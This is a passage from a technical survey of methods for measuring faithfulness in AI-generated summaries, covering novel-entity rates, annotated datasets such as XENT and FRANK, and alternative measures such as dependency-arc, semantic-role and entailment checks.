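Some of the other claims that the second judge accepted are harder to defend. One was a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never made. The symptoms and the patient's daily ibuprofen suggest an ulcer, and the doctor stopped the ibuprofen and started a drug to protect the stomach lining, but was still waiting for test results. Another was that the patient was "in no acute distress". The judge accepted this as a standard phrase for someone with normal vital signs, although the conversation includes no vital signs.

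The similar averages of 9.1% and 10.4% are also weaker support than they seem, because the judge and the annotators may have rejected different claims. The sample note for this conversation describes the patient as 54 years old, but nobody mentions an age. It also gives a smoking history of "15 pack-years", which means years of smoking multiplied by packs per day. The patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years, so the figure is right only if he smoked about a pack a day. A novel-entity count would flag the age but could miss the pack-years figure, because the number 15 appears in the conversation.

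*AgenticSum* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its instructions for finding hallucinations in clinical summaries forbid the use of medical knowledge or plausible inference, so an inferred diagnosis counts as a hallucination. This rule is safer for diagnoses, because anyone who reads "peptic ulcer disease" in a medical record will assume that a doctor diagnosed it. For synonyms, it only creates more false alarms.

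#### Broader terms and abbreviations

Matching concept identifiers fails when a summary correctly uses a broader term than the source, because the two concepts have different identifiers. For example, the notes may mention warfarin where a summary for the patient says "blood thinner". A program can handle this with a vocabulary such as SNOMED CT, which records which concepts are kinds of others. It should accept a more general term but not a more specific one, so a summary may turn "type 2 diabetes" into "diabetes" but should not add "type 2" when the notes say only "diabetes".

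Expanding an abbreviation is equally legitimate, but a wrong expansion can be dangerous. In medical notes, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. A program that accepts every listed expansion will accept "multiple sclerosis" in a summary even if the notes are about the patient's heart. The program needs to work out the meaning from the surrounding notes before it accepts an expansion. If it can't, flagging the expansion for a person to check is safer.

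## How often a novel entity is an error

A flagged entity may be a differently written form of something in the source, a true detail from outside the source, or an invention. Finding out how often each occurs requires people to check the entities one by one. Two research groups have done this with BART summaries, one on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail.

### Labelled entities in XSum summaries

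Cao and colleagues built the XENT dataset by labelling all 2,838 entities in 800 summaries that BART had written for XSum test articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students did the annotation. They first decided whether the article supported an entity and, if it did not, searched the web to check whether the entity was correct anyway.

| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
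| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Edinburgh Zoo", in a summary of an article about its pandas |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% | "Cardiff", where the article names a park but not its city |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% | "the Waverley cafe", as the site of a siege in Sydney |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea Bay Power Station", where Swansea was a victim's home town |

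The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81 on a sample of 800 entities. They labelled an entity as untrue if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it, so the 421 entities labelled untrue may include some correct but obscure details. Excluding intrinsic errors, at least 441 of the 862 unsupported entities (51%) were true.

A true addition can be useful. The summary that included Mr Juncker's first name also gave his office, European Commission President, which the article leaves out. The title was correct at the time and helps a reader who doesn't know who he is.

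Cao and colleagues also tested a plain overlap check on 30% of the summaries, after removing the intrinsic errors. The check treats any entity absent from the article as both unsupported and untrue. It classified support correctly for 92.9% of entities, but truth for only 81.3%. About 85% of the entities in XENT are supported or true, so a program that called every entity true would have scored slightly higher on truth than the check.

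If the test sample had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, these accuracies also give a rough estimate of how often a flagged entity is unsupported or not shown to be true. At least about 80% of the flagged entities were unsupported, even if all the check's mistakes about support were false alarms. When used to judge truth, the check misclassified about 19% of entities, and 15% of entities were not shown to be true. Even if the check flagged all of that 15%, they made up only 15 of every 34 flags, or about 45%. On XSum, then, a flag is good evidence that the article does not support an entity, but more than half of the flagged entities were correct.

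In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found a much higher error rate, with over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations being erroneous. The rate was higher partly because they tested older, weaker systems. They also judged whole summaries instead of single entities, so one false detail made a summary erroneous even if its other additions were true.

### Entities without an exact match in CNN/DailyMail

In the study by Akani and colleagues, annotators checked 145 unmatched entities from 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries, and 145 entities with an exact match. They decided whether the summary used each entity in the right context. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

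| Entity | Number | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match in the article | 145 | 90% |
| Variant of an entity in the article | 86 | 90% |
| Absent, but a reader could infer it | 17 | 88% |
| Hallucinated | 42 | not applicable |

Akani and colleagues report that 42 of the 59 entities from outside the article (71%) were hallucinations. People had already identified and excluded 86 variants of entities in the article. A program that accepts only exact matches would flag those variants too, and only 42 of its 145 flags (29%) would be hallucinations. How often a novel entity is an error therefore depends heavily on how well the program recognises variants.

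Summaries misused even some entities that were in the article. About 10% of these appeared in the wrong context, such as a person credited with somebody else's action. About 53 of the 145 entities without an exact match (36%) were wrong in some way, counting hallucinations as well as misused variants and inferences, compared with about 15 of the 145 with an exact match. So an entity without an exact match was three to four times as likely to be wrong.

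The sample was small and deliberately unusual. Akani and colleagues had BART generate 77 candidate summaries of each article, using several methods that add randomness, and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. These summaries had a novel-entity rate of 4.6%, compared with 0.5% for BART's normal output. From them, the researchers selected only summaries with at least one entity that had an exact match and at least one that did not. They also chose equal numbers of matched and unmatched entities, so the sample does not show how common unmatched entities are. Even if the 145 unmatched entities were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 29% would run from about 22% to 37%. The interval should be wider because errors in the same summary are often related.

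The annotators counted an entity as hallucinated if accepting it required outside knowledge, even when a web search might have confirmed it, so the 29% figure is not the share of flagged entities that were false. They would probably have counted Juncker's office as hallucinated for this reason.

### Why the two datasets differ so much

At least 80% of the flagged entities were unsupported in XENT, but only 29% were hallucinated in the CNN/DailyMail sample. Some of this gap comes from differences in the matching rules and in how the summaries were selected. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in how often the systems add entities.

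Suppose a program catches every unsupported entity but also flags 5% of the supported ones, because the summary writes them differently from the source. The table shows what this program would flag in two sets of 1,000 entities.

| | Unsupported | Supported | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that often adds entities | 300 | 700 | 35 | 90% |
| System that rarely adds entities | 10 | 990 | about 50 | 17% |

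The program is equally good in both rows. In the second, hallucinations are so rare that the program's mistakes outnumber them five to one.

BART trained on XSum resembles the system in the first row, because it was trained on references that add details. CNN/DailyMail's references stay closer to the text, and 17% of their words are new, about half the share in XSum. BART learned to copy most names when trained on these references, so the few entities without an exact match were often variants of names in the source.

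The matching rule matters more for better systems, because they add fewer entities. Current language models add far fewer than BART did on XSum, so a strict rule that worked well on XENT could produce mostly false alarms on their summaries.

### How EntFA separates true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues built a detector called EntFA to make this distinction, which an overlap check cannot make. They later used its labels to reward summarisers during training.

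EntFA removes an entity from the summary and estimates how likely a language model is to fill the gap with the same words. It does this twice:

prior = P(entity | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(entity | rest of the summary, article)

The prior comes from an ordinary BART model without access to the article. The posterior comes from a BART model that Cao and colleagues trained to restore missing entities in XSum summaries using the article. If an entity has several tokens, EntFA multiplies their probabilities. Both models use the words on either side of the gap, whereas a summariser generates a name before the words that follow it. The extra context leaves less uncertainty about what kind of word belongs in the gap, so the probability is a better guide to whether the entity is right.

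The idea is that the article should make a correct entity more likely, even if it never states it. A report of a speech about asylum quotas to the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" a very likely first name for Mr Juncker. It gives no such support to an invented name, so both probabilities should stay low. The average posteriors in XENT fit this expectation:

| Entity | Average posterior |
|---|---|
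| Supported | 0.76 |
| Unsupported but true | 0.60 |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 0.13 |

The third input is whether the entity appears in the article. EntFA passes all three to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and gives the new entity the label most of them have.

#### What it adds to a plain overlap check

EntFA is barely better than the overlap check at deciding whether the article supports an entity. Its accuracy was 93.1% against 92.9%, a difference of one or two entities in a test sample of roughly 800. EntFA improved accuracy more in judging whether an entity is factually correct, from 81.3% to 91.0%.

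Removing EntFA's inputs one at a time shows how much each contributes to that gain. The F1 score for truth fell from 81.8 to 70.3 without the posterior but only to 80.1 without the prior, so EntFA would work nearly as well with one language model instead of two. For judgements about support, removing the overlap input lowered F1 the most, from 91.9 to 74.8.

Cao and colleagues also compared EntFA's labels with the journalists' reference summaries. In the output of a BART model trained on noisy data, EntFA classified as true 7,358 entities that were not in the articles. Half of them appeared in the reference summaries, compared with 13% of the entities it classified as untrue. A one-sentence reference can omit true details, so 50% is a lower limit on the share that were correct.

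#### Where it fails

EntFA does much worse when it has to choose between three labels instead of two.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Unsupported but true | 60.8% | 84.9% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 71.4% | 56.2% |

Nearly 40% of the entities that EntFA labelled as true additions were not true additions. The published figures imply that roughly a quarter were entities the annotators could not confirm, and most of the others were entities the article supported. EntFA also missed 44% of the untrue entities, so anyone who used it to keep true additions would also keep a large share of the untrue ones.

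*Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested EntFA on a new benchmark of 1,336 summaries, split about evenly between correct summaries, summaries with a true addition and summaries with a false one. EntFA's F1 score was 0.321, barely above the 0.319 for random guessing. On summaries from the 2020 human study, it scored 0.343 against 0.258 for guessing.

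The benchmark is artificial, so EntFA's poor result on it counts somewhat less against the method. Qi and colleagues inserted short Wikidata descriptions after names, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast". For the false versions, they inserted the description of something unrelated. EntFA judges names and numbers, and these descriptions often contain neither. The result shows that EntFA transfers poorly to other kinds of addition, but not that it is useless for entities.

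Language models also struggled with the benchmark. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.46, or 0.50 when it could look up evidence. True additions were its main difficulty. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of its mistakes and found that in 19 it had reported no hallucination, either because it already knew the added fact or because it assumed the article contained it. Newer models may do better, but more knowledge does not necessarily help, because a model must ignore what it knows when judging whether the article supports the summary.

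#### Where the true additions come from

BART could have learned about Juncker from its pretraining text or from other BBC stories in XSum. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a second gap-filling model on CNN/DailyMail. Many true additions had a high posterior under the XSum model and a very low one under the CNN/DailyMail model. For the additions with the largest difference, Cao and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar documents from each dataset. The added entity appeared an average of 2.19 times in the XSum documents and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail documents. BART had therefore learned many of its true additions from the XSum training set.

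Facts learned this way can go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, but a summariser trained on XSum's articles from 2010 to 2017 may still call him the Commission's president, or add his name when a new story mentions the president without naming them. The finding that 51% of unsupported entities were true comes from test articles of the same period as the training data, and the share would probably be lower for the same system on today's news.

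### Should a true addition count as a fault?

Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can improve a summary by supplying background that readers need. Maynez and colleagues compare them to the colour and context in a good sports report. People who write summaries also draw on what they know, and the BBC's journalists did so constantly.

Some evaluations distinguish harmless additions from errors. For *FaithBench* (2024), Bao, Li and colleagues had people mark unsupported passages in summaries from ten language models. They classed a passage as "benign" if the source clearly did not support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic did, so that a reader would accept or welcome it. A benign passage was the worst problem found in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries. The model ranked fourth, with a hallucination rate of 49%, when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh,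 with a rate of 84%, when questionable and benign ones counted too. These rates are high because the study used examples on which automatic detectors disagreed, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the treatment of harmless additions.

People also find it hard to agree on what is harmless. In FaithBench, agreement on the clear cases (consistent or unwanted) was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.58 when cases labelled benign were counted as consistent and those labelled questionable were a separate category. Both figures are from after the annotators discussed their differences. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

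One reason to treat every unsupported addition as an error is that a summary is meant to report what a particular document says. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true, but it misreports the passage. Silently correcting the source would be a serious error in a summary of a witness statement or a disputed scientific paper.

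True and false additions also look the same on the page. A reader cannot tell from the summaries alone that "Waverley" is wrong in the one about the siege in Sydney, or that "Cardiff" is right in the one about the chameleon found in Marl Park. If about half of the additions are true, as in XENT, a careful reader has to look up all of them, which takes much of the time a summary is meant to save.

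*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* accepts general medical knowledge and routine advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, without support from the hospital record, but requires all facts about the patient to come from that record. An unrecorded diagnosis is therefore a hallucination even if it is plausible. This is a sensible compromise, and a similar rule for news could allow a summary to add a well-known person's office but not an extra casualty figure.

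A novel-entity rate fits the strict view better, since it measures whether entities are absent from the source, not whether the additions are true. Where true additions are welcome, the rate will overstate the number of errors, by a factor of about two on XSum. EntFA is too unreliable to correct this automatically. It is safer to treat additions as unsupported by default and have a person look up the flagged ones, which is quick when there are only one or two per summary.

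### Names, dates, numbers and terms

Some types of novel entity are more worth flagging than others, but the available evidence for this is indirect. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Akani and colleagues break their results down by type, and no human annotation of summaries appears to give separate error rates for novel names, dates, numbers and technical terms.

The closest human analysis is in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which re-examined the 500 XSum reference summaries from the 2020 human study. It found unsupported named entities in 35.9% of the summaries and unsupported numbers or quantities in 18.2%. Journalists wrote these summaries, so most of the additions were presumably correct. The percentages show the kinds of detail a system trained on XSum learns to add, but not how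 often the details it adds are correct.

A study of text written from memory gives a rough idea of which types of entity models get wrong. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 157 short biographies by ChatGPT. GPT-4o drafted the labels, which they then checked by hand. They found that 36% of the numbers were false, compared with 31% of proper nouns overall and only 13% of people's names. The rate for people is low partly because each prompt named the person to write about. A summariser that adds a detail from memory may make similar mistakes, although it also has the article for context.

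In a study of company reports, Cao, Raman and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 5% by hand. If that rate applies to Claude 2, at most about a fifth of its novel numbers were errors. In the clinical notes that Vachhani and colleagues studied, the literal judge rejected over three times as many claims as the human annotators did. Even if it rejected every claim they did, at most about 30% of its rejections were errors by their standard. This figure covers whole claims, so it is only a rough guide to the error rate for novel technical terms.

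The more common a type of entity is, the more it can affect the overall rate. Names are the most common type in news. Zhao and colleagues counted the quantities in BART's summaries of 11,334 XSum test articles. Dates appeared in 34% of the summaries, plain numbers in 26%, ordinals such as "third" in 12%, amounts of money in under 2% and percentages in 1%.

| Type | How often a novel one is an error | How common it is | How reliably a program can match it |
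|---|---|---|---|
| Names | No direct figure; 31% of proper nouns were false in biographies written from memory | About two per XSum reference | Well for surnames and places, badly for added first names |
| Dates | No direct figure | In 34% of BART's XSum summaries | Badly, unless it converts formats and knows the publication date |
| Numbers and amounts | Perhaps a fifth at most in Claude 2's financial summaries; 36% of numbers were false in the biographies | Plain numbers in 26% of BART's XSum summaries, money in under 2% | Well for copied digits, badly for rounded or calculated figures |
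| Technical terms | Perhaps 30% at most in clinical notes, with literal matching | Rare in news, but a fifth of the words in doctors' accounts of hospital stays | Badly, without a specialist vocabulary |

The error rates in the second column come from different systems, tasks and matching rules, so they can't be used to rank the entity types. There is better evidence for how the types differ in matching. A name that shares no word with the article, such as "UK" in the summary of the coffee study, is probably the most useful flag in news summaries, because few harmless rewordings produce one. Names are also common enough for the rate to be informative.

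Novel dates are probably the weakest sign of an error. Many are reformatted or worked out from phrases such as "last month", and a system can often guess the right year because XSum's articles span only eight years.

Novel numbers fall somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues describe a summary in which "three" fugitives had been arrested. The article never gives the number, but a reader can work it out from the events. Their program for correcting hallucinations replaced "three" with "two", which was in the article, and made a correct summary wrong. A novel amount of money is much stronger evidence of an error when the source contains none.

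A researcher could calculate some of the missing error rates from XENT. Its 862 unsupported entities are already labelled as true or false, so they would only need to be sorted by type and counted. That would give usable figures for names, dates and plain numbers, but not for money, because 800 XSum summaries contain only about a dozen amounts. Error rates for technical terms would need a new annotation of medical or legal summaries.

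## Errors that add no new entity

A summary can be false even though every name and number in it comes from the source. In the CNN/DailyMail annotation, about a tenth of the entities with an exact match in the source appeared in the wrong context. A better matching rule cannot detect these errors, because the entities really are in the source.

### Six false summaries with a rate of zero

Suppose an article consists of these sentences:

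> In March, Ines Moreau replaced Tomas Lind as head of Calder Water. In April, a leak at the firm's Whitby plant affected 300 homes, but Calder Water did not close the plant. Calder Water cut 120 jobs in May and may sell the plant to Norwood Energy.

Each summary below is false, yet its novel-entity rate is zero, even with exact matching and all entity types included.

| Error | Summary | Why the match does not establish support |
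|---|---|---|
| Two people swapped | Tomas Lind replaced Ines Moreau as head of Calder Water. | Both names are in the article, but in the opposite roles |
| Number moved | The leak affected 120 homes. | The article's 120 refers to jobs |
| Negation dropped | Calder Water closed the plant. | "Calder Water" matches with or without the "not" |
| Cause invented | Calder Water cut 120 jobs because of the leak. | The article reports both events but does not connect them |
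| Possibility stated as fact | Calder Water will sell the plant to Norwood Energy. | The article names the buyer of a sale that may never happen |
| Two events merged | In April, Calder Water cut 120 jobs at the Whitby plant. | The month and the place belong to the leak |

A novel-entity count reduces both texts to lists of entities, which loses who did what. "Moreau replaced Lind" and "Lind replaced Moreau" give identical lists, so no score computed from the lists alone can distinguish them. Comparing entity types doesn't help with the moved number or the merged events, since 120 and 300 are both plain numbers and April and May are both dates. The errors in the other three summaries are a missing "not", an added "because of" and a "may" changed to "will". None of these words is an entity, so the count would miss them even with perfect NER.

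Kryściński and colleagues give a real example from a news story about a woman in police custody and her quadriplegic son. The system's summary gave the son his mother's name and age and said he could not be extradited, which was true only of her.

### How common they were in older systems

For *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov had crowd workers check 2,250 summaries, sentence by sentence, for seven types of error. The summaries came from five systems on CNN/DailyMail and four on XSum, and 60% contained at least one error. The table shows how often each type occurred among the incorrect summaries. Some columns add up to more than 100%, presumably because one summary can contain several types.

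| Type of error | All systems | BART, CNN/DailyMail | BertS2S, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity for the action | 36% | 25% | 25% |
| Information from outside the article | 27% | 17% | 38% |
| Wrong circumstance, such as time or place | 13% | 8% | 23% |
| Ungrammatical to the point of being meaningless | 12% | 17% | 3% |
| Wrong relation or verb | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Pronoun or other reference wrong or unclear | 10% | 33% | 0% |
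| Wrong link between statements | 3% | 4% | 0% |

Under FRANK's definitions, a name that the article never mentions belongs in the second row. The other rows cover errors that a summary can make with the article's own entities. Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate a wrong entity with an article that reports the approval of an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and also mentions work on a COVID-19 vaccine. The false summary states that the COVID-19 vaccine was approved in 2019.

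Two separate measurements of BART on CNN/DailyMail suggest that a novel-entity count would miss most errors. About a quarter of BART's summaries in FRANK were incorrect, but Akani and colleagues found a novel entity in fewer than 4% of its summaries on the same dataset. Even if all of those entities were errors, the count would flag only about one in six incorrect summaries.

On XSum, outside information is much more common, and FRANK probably understates it. FRANK's BertS2S summaries come from the 2020 human study, which found extrinsic hallucinations in 88% of the hallucinated BertS2S summaries, but FRANK's figure for outside information is 38%. The most likely explanation is that FRANK's annotators put many invented names and dates under "wrong entity" or "wrong circumstance". Even when all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only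 0.39 (Fleiss's kappa).

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found the same problem when they combined nine annotated datasets for *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. The mix of error types differed between datasets even for the same summarisers. They also found 98 identical summaries that had different labels in FRANK and the 2020 study on the simpler question of whether the summary was consistent.

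A later annotation of XSum summaries fits the 2020 result better. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports errors in 71.1% of its examples. Extrinsic errors appeared in 58.8% of all examples, intrinsic errors in 22.0%, and both in 9.6%. About 12% of the summaries, or roughly one in six of those with errors, therefore had only intrinsic errors. A novel-entity count could catch a larger share of errors on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, although an extrinsic error need not involve a name or number.

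### Unsupported inference in language models

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, studied how two language models from 2023, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, summarised everyday conversations. Two professional fact-checkers marked the unsupported passages. A linguist on the research team then sorted these into types, along with BART errors that annotators on earlier projects had marked.

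In one conversation, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". This is a reasonable guess, but neither speaker states it. Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, meaning one based on indirect evidence in the conversation. "Son" is an ordinary noun, so the addition does not affect the novel-entity rate.

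| | BART | GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inferences, as a share of all errors | 1% | about 38% |
| Logical errors, as a share of all errors | over 50% | 17% |
| Statements or actions credited to the wrong person, as a share of referential errors | 5% | 58% |

Logical errors include wrong negations and events in the wrong order. Referential errors connect a pronoun, statement or action to the wrong person. They were about equally common in both groups, but BART mostly confused pronouns, while the language models more often credited something to the wrong speaker. A novel-entity count cannot detect a wrong speaker because both speakers are in the source.

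These results show a shift towards unsupported inference but not away from invented names, because BART's errors in these conversations were mostly logical ones. The size of the shift is uncertain, since different people marked the two sets of errors and BART's annotators may have let plausible inferences pass. Conversations probably encourage inference more than news does, because speakers leave out what they both know. About 23% of GPT-4's dialogue summaries contained an inconsistency, whereas Ferracane and colleagues cite an earlier finding of under 5% for GPT-3's news summaries.

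Some inferences introduce a new entity. Ferracane and colleagues mention the risk that a model will infer diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar. Medical NER could flag "diabetes" if nobody in the conversation used the word. A count can therefore catch an inference only if the inferred detail is a name, number or technical term.

Models also still add information from outside the source. *TofuEval* (2024) tested language models on topic-focused summaries of longer dialogues. When the dialogue barely mentioned the topic, most models, though not GPT-3.5-Turbo, added significantly more outside information. The benchmark also introduced two new error categories, faulty reasoning and opinions stated as fact, both of which can occur without a new entity.

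Two larger collections, GenAudit and LLM-AggreFact, contribute less to this question. GenAudit contains human corrections of language-model summaries of news, Reddit posts and clinical conversations, and LLM-AggreFact combines fact-checking data from many subject areas. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) use both to test automatic measures in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, but they use labels for whether a text is consistent and give no counts by type of error.

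The evidence therefore shows that unsupported inference was a major kind of error in dialogue summaries written by 2023 models. To show that it has replaced invented names in general, researchers would need to apply the same error labels to old and current systems' summaries of the same sources, including news and long documents.

### A breakdown by subject that is hard to trust

Katwe and colleagues give a more recent breakdown, which appears to show that relation errors are the most common kind in most subjects.

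| Texts | Relation errors | Entity errors | Quantity errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 51.8% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Legal | 48.9% | 33.6% | 17.5% |
| News | 42.5% | 38.2% | 19.3% |
| Financial | 35.7% | 25.1% | 39.2% |

The paper does not explain how the researchers identified or labelled these errors. One passage describes three annotators who rated the entities, relations and numbers in each summary, but the ethics statement says that the researchers collected no new human data. If the labels come from the paper's automatic indices, the faults in those formulas also affect the labels.

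One of the five sets consists of human-written summaries in which the researchers swapped numbers and reversed relations. If the breakdown includes that set, it partly reflects which errors they chose to insert. The "financial" articles, like the "legal" ones, are CNN/DailyMail news stories filtered by topic. They average 11.4 quantities each, compared with 3.2 in the general news articles, so a higher share of quantity errors is plausible. But neither the 39% for financial documents nor the 36% to 52% for relation errors is a usable estimate.

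### Why long sources weaken the count

A longer source gives a system more wrong entities to choose from. A summary of a news story with three people can credit one person's action to either of the other two, while a summary of a novel with 60 characters can credit it to any of the other 59. None of these errors adds a new entity, because all the names are in the source.

An invented name is also more likely to match a source name by accident when the source contains more names. Suppose the program counts any shared word as a match, and an invented name has a 0.5% chance of sharing a word, such as a common first name, with any one name in the source. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one match among k names is 1 − 0.995^k.

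| Different names in the source | Chance that an invented name has a match |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

The 0.5% figure is an assumption. Requiring the full name to match would make accidental matches much rarer, but it would not catch a real character in the wrong role. Numbers can match by accident too, as the calculation for annual reports showed. A novel-entity rate of 2% is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for a summary of a book than for a summary of a short article.

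*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether language models can find errors in summaries of fiction, using sources of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its eight types of error include wrong numbers, events in the wrong order, false causes and reversed negations. The researchers deliberately balanced the types, so the benchmark cannot show how often each occurs naturally. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors in the order of events, which can leave every name and number unchanged.

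Source length affected the models differently. Between the shortest and longest sources, the balanced accuracy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet (its average accuracy on correct and incorrect summaries) fell from 75.5% to 67%, while that of DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 78.5% to 83%. Only 100 summaries had sources of the longest length, so the figures for that length are uncertain by seven to nine percentage points.

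Searching only the part of the source that a summary sentence covers can limit accidental matches. *LongNovel* tries this with language-model judges. It splits the source and the summary into pieces and pairs them in narrative order. If a piece seems unsupported, the judge checks it again against the whole source. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 81% to 83%, which is well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-v3's fell from 68% to 51%, because one wrong verdict on any piece causes a correct summary to be rejected. In a novel-entity count, a narrower search would prevent some accidental matches but would flag a correct name if the relevant passage refers to the person only as "she".

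### Checking how the entities are connected

A more direct remedy is to compare entities along with the words around them. For a number, the program can record the noun it counts, so that "120 jobs" no longer supports "120 homes". Katwe and colleagues record this context in their quantity index, but use it only to choose between several matching numbers. If the source contains 120 only once, the index accepts any 120 in the summary, whatever it counts.

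#### Dependency arcs

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, and each link is called an arc. In "Tomas Lind replaced Ines Moreau", one arc marks Lind as the subject of "replaced" and another marks Moreau as its object. Dependency arc entailment (DAE) uses a trained classifier to predict whether the source supports each arc, so it can reject the swapped names even though both are in the article. It can also check the arc that connects the job cuts to the leak. A dropped negation is harder to catch because the summary has no arc for the missing word, so the classifier has to detect the "not" in the source.

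Pagnoni and colleagues found that DAE was the best of the measures they tested at detecting wrong references and wrong links between statements. But its overall correlation with human judgements was only 0.25 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.04 on XSum, after they controlled for differences between systems and datasets. The version they tested accepted only 128 tokens of article and summary combined, so it could not use most of a long article.

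DAE is also less accurate on summaries from newer systems. Tang and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, a metric on which random guessing scores 50%, on CNN/DailyMail summaries. It reached 69.7% for systems older than the Transformer, but only 59.4% for BART, PEGASUS and T5. Newer systems make fewer obvious mistakes, such as repetition, and their remaining errors are subtler.

#### Semantic roles

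*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) describes SRLScore, which compares the events in a summary with those in its source. Software turns each verb and the phrases attached to it into a record with seven slots: agent (who or what performs the action), negation, relation, patient (who or what undergoes the action), recipient, time and location. "Mueller gave Mary a book yesterday in Berlin" fills every slot except negation.

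The program compares each record from the summary with all the records from the source and keeps the best match. With equal weights and simple yes-or-no matching, the score for one record is:

score = filled slots that match / all filled slots in the summary's record

The score for the whole summary is the average over its records. The table applies the formula to the six false summaries about Calder Water, ignoring harmless differences in wording and verb form.

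| Error | Slots that match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two people swapped | relation only | 1/3 |
| Number moved | agent and relation | 2/3 |
| Two events merged | agent, relation and patient, but not time or location | 3/5 |
| Negation dropped | all | 1 |
| Cause invented | all | 1 |
| Possibility stated as fact | all | 1 |

SRLScore improves on the novel-entity count for the first three errors but misses the other three. It has no slots for causes or for words such as "may". It has a slot for negation, but the formula ignores any slot that the summary leaves empty. This rule is meant to avoid penalising a summary for leaving out a date, but it also means that a summary loses marks for wrongly adding "not" and none for leaving it out.

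SRLScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.67 on one set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, 0.43 on another and 0.20 on XSum. Linking pronouns to the names they refer to raised the XSum figure to 0.27. These results are slightly inflated because they use whichever way of comparing slots worked best on each dataset. The correlations did not differ significantly from those of other measures designed to assess factual consistency.

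#### Subject, verb and object

Katwe and colleagues use a simpler record of subject, verb and object in their relation index. Across 16 summarisers, the index had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.15 for their entity index. The 0.51 is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that relations carry information about faithfulness that lists of entities lack. The relation index treats two records as equivalent if a language model gives them similar enough vectors. If it compares whole records this way, "Lind replaced Moreau" could still match "Moreau replaced Lind", because they contain the same words.

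### Omission

A summary can leave out important information without adding anything false. Katwe and colleagues give the example of a source that reports a bank's higher revenue and the $1.5bn it set aside for bad loans. A summary that mentions only the revenue has a novel-entity rate of zero and is fully supported by the source, but it could badly mislead an investor. Detecting such omissions requires a measure of what the summary should have included, such as recall against a human-written summary.

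Some omissions make a summary false. Ferracane and colleagues count a missing detail as a logical error if including it would have made the statement correct. Dropping the "not" from the sentence about the Whitby plant is an extreme case.

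## How the count compares with other measures of faithfulness

A novel-entity count checks only names, numbers and terms. Most other automatic measures of faithfulness check whole statements, so they may catch a swapped name or an invented cause. But they are slower and harder to inspect, and their error rates are often high.

### How the alternatives work

Entailment models take two texts and estimate the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, so they are less reliable on whole articles. In one example from *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), such a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article implied its summary, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence.

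SummaC solves this by comparing every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the article. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these. In the example, the highest scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67, and the 0.04 makes the unsupported sentence easy to spot. Because a single high score can be a fluke, SummaC-Conv replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores for a sentence. Entailment models share a weakness with the entity count. They tend to treat shared wording as a sign of support (*Falsesum*, 2022).

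Question-answering measures, such as QuestEval and QAFactEval, pick a name or noun phrase from the summary and generate a question that it answers. A model then answers the question using only the source, and the score falls if its answer differs from the phrase. Because the question is generated from the summary, it can repeat the summary's errors. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) describes a summary that correctly mentions a collection of matchbox labels but invents the detail "for the past 15 years". The question about the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The source doesn't contain an answer to that question, so the measure wrongly marks the matchbox labels as an error.

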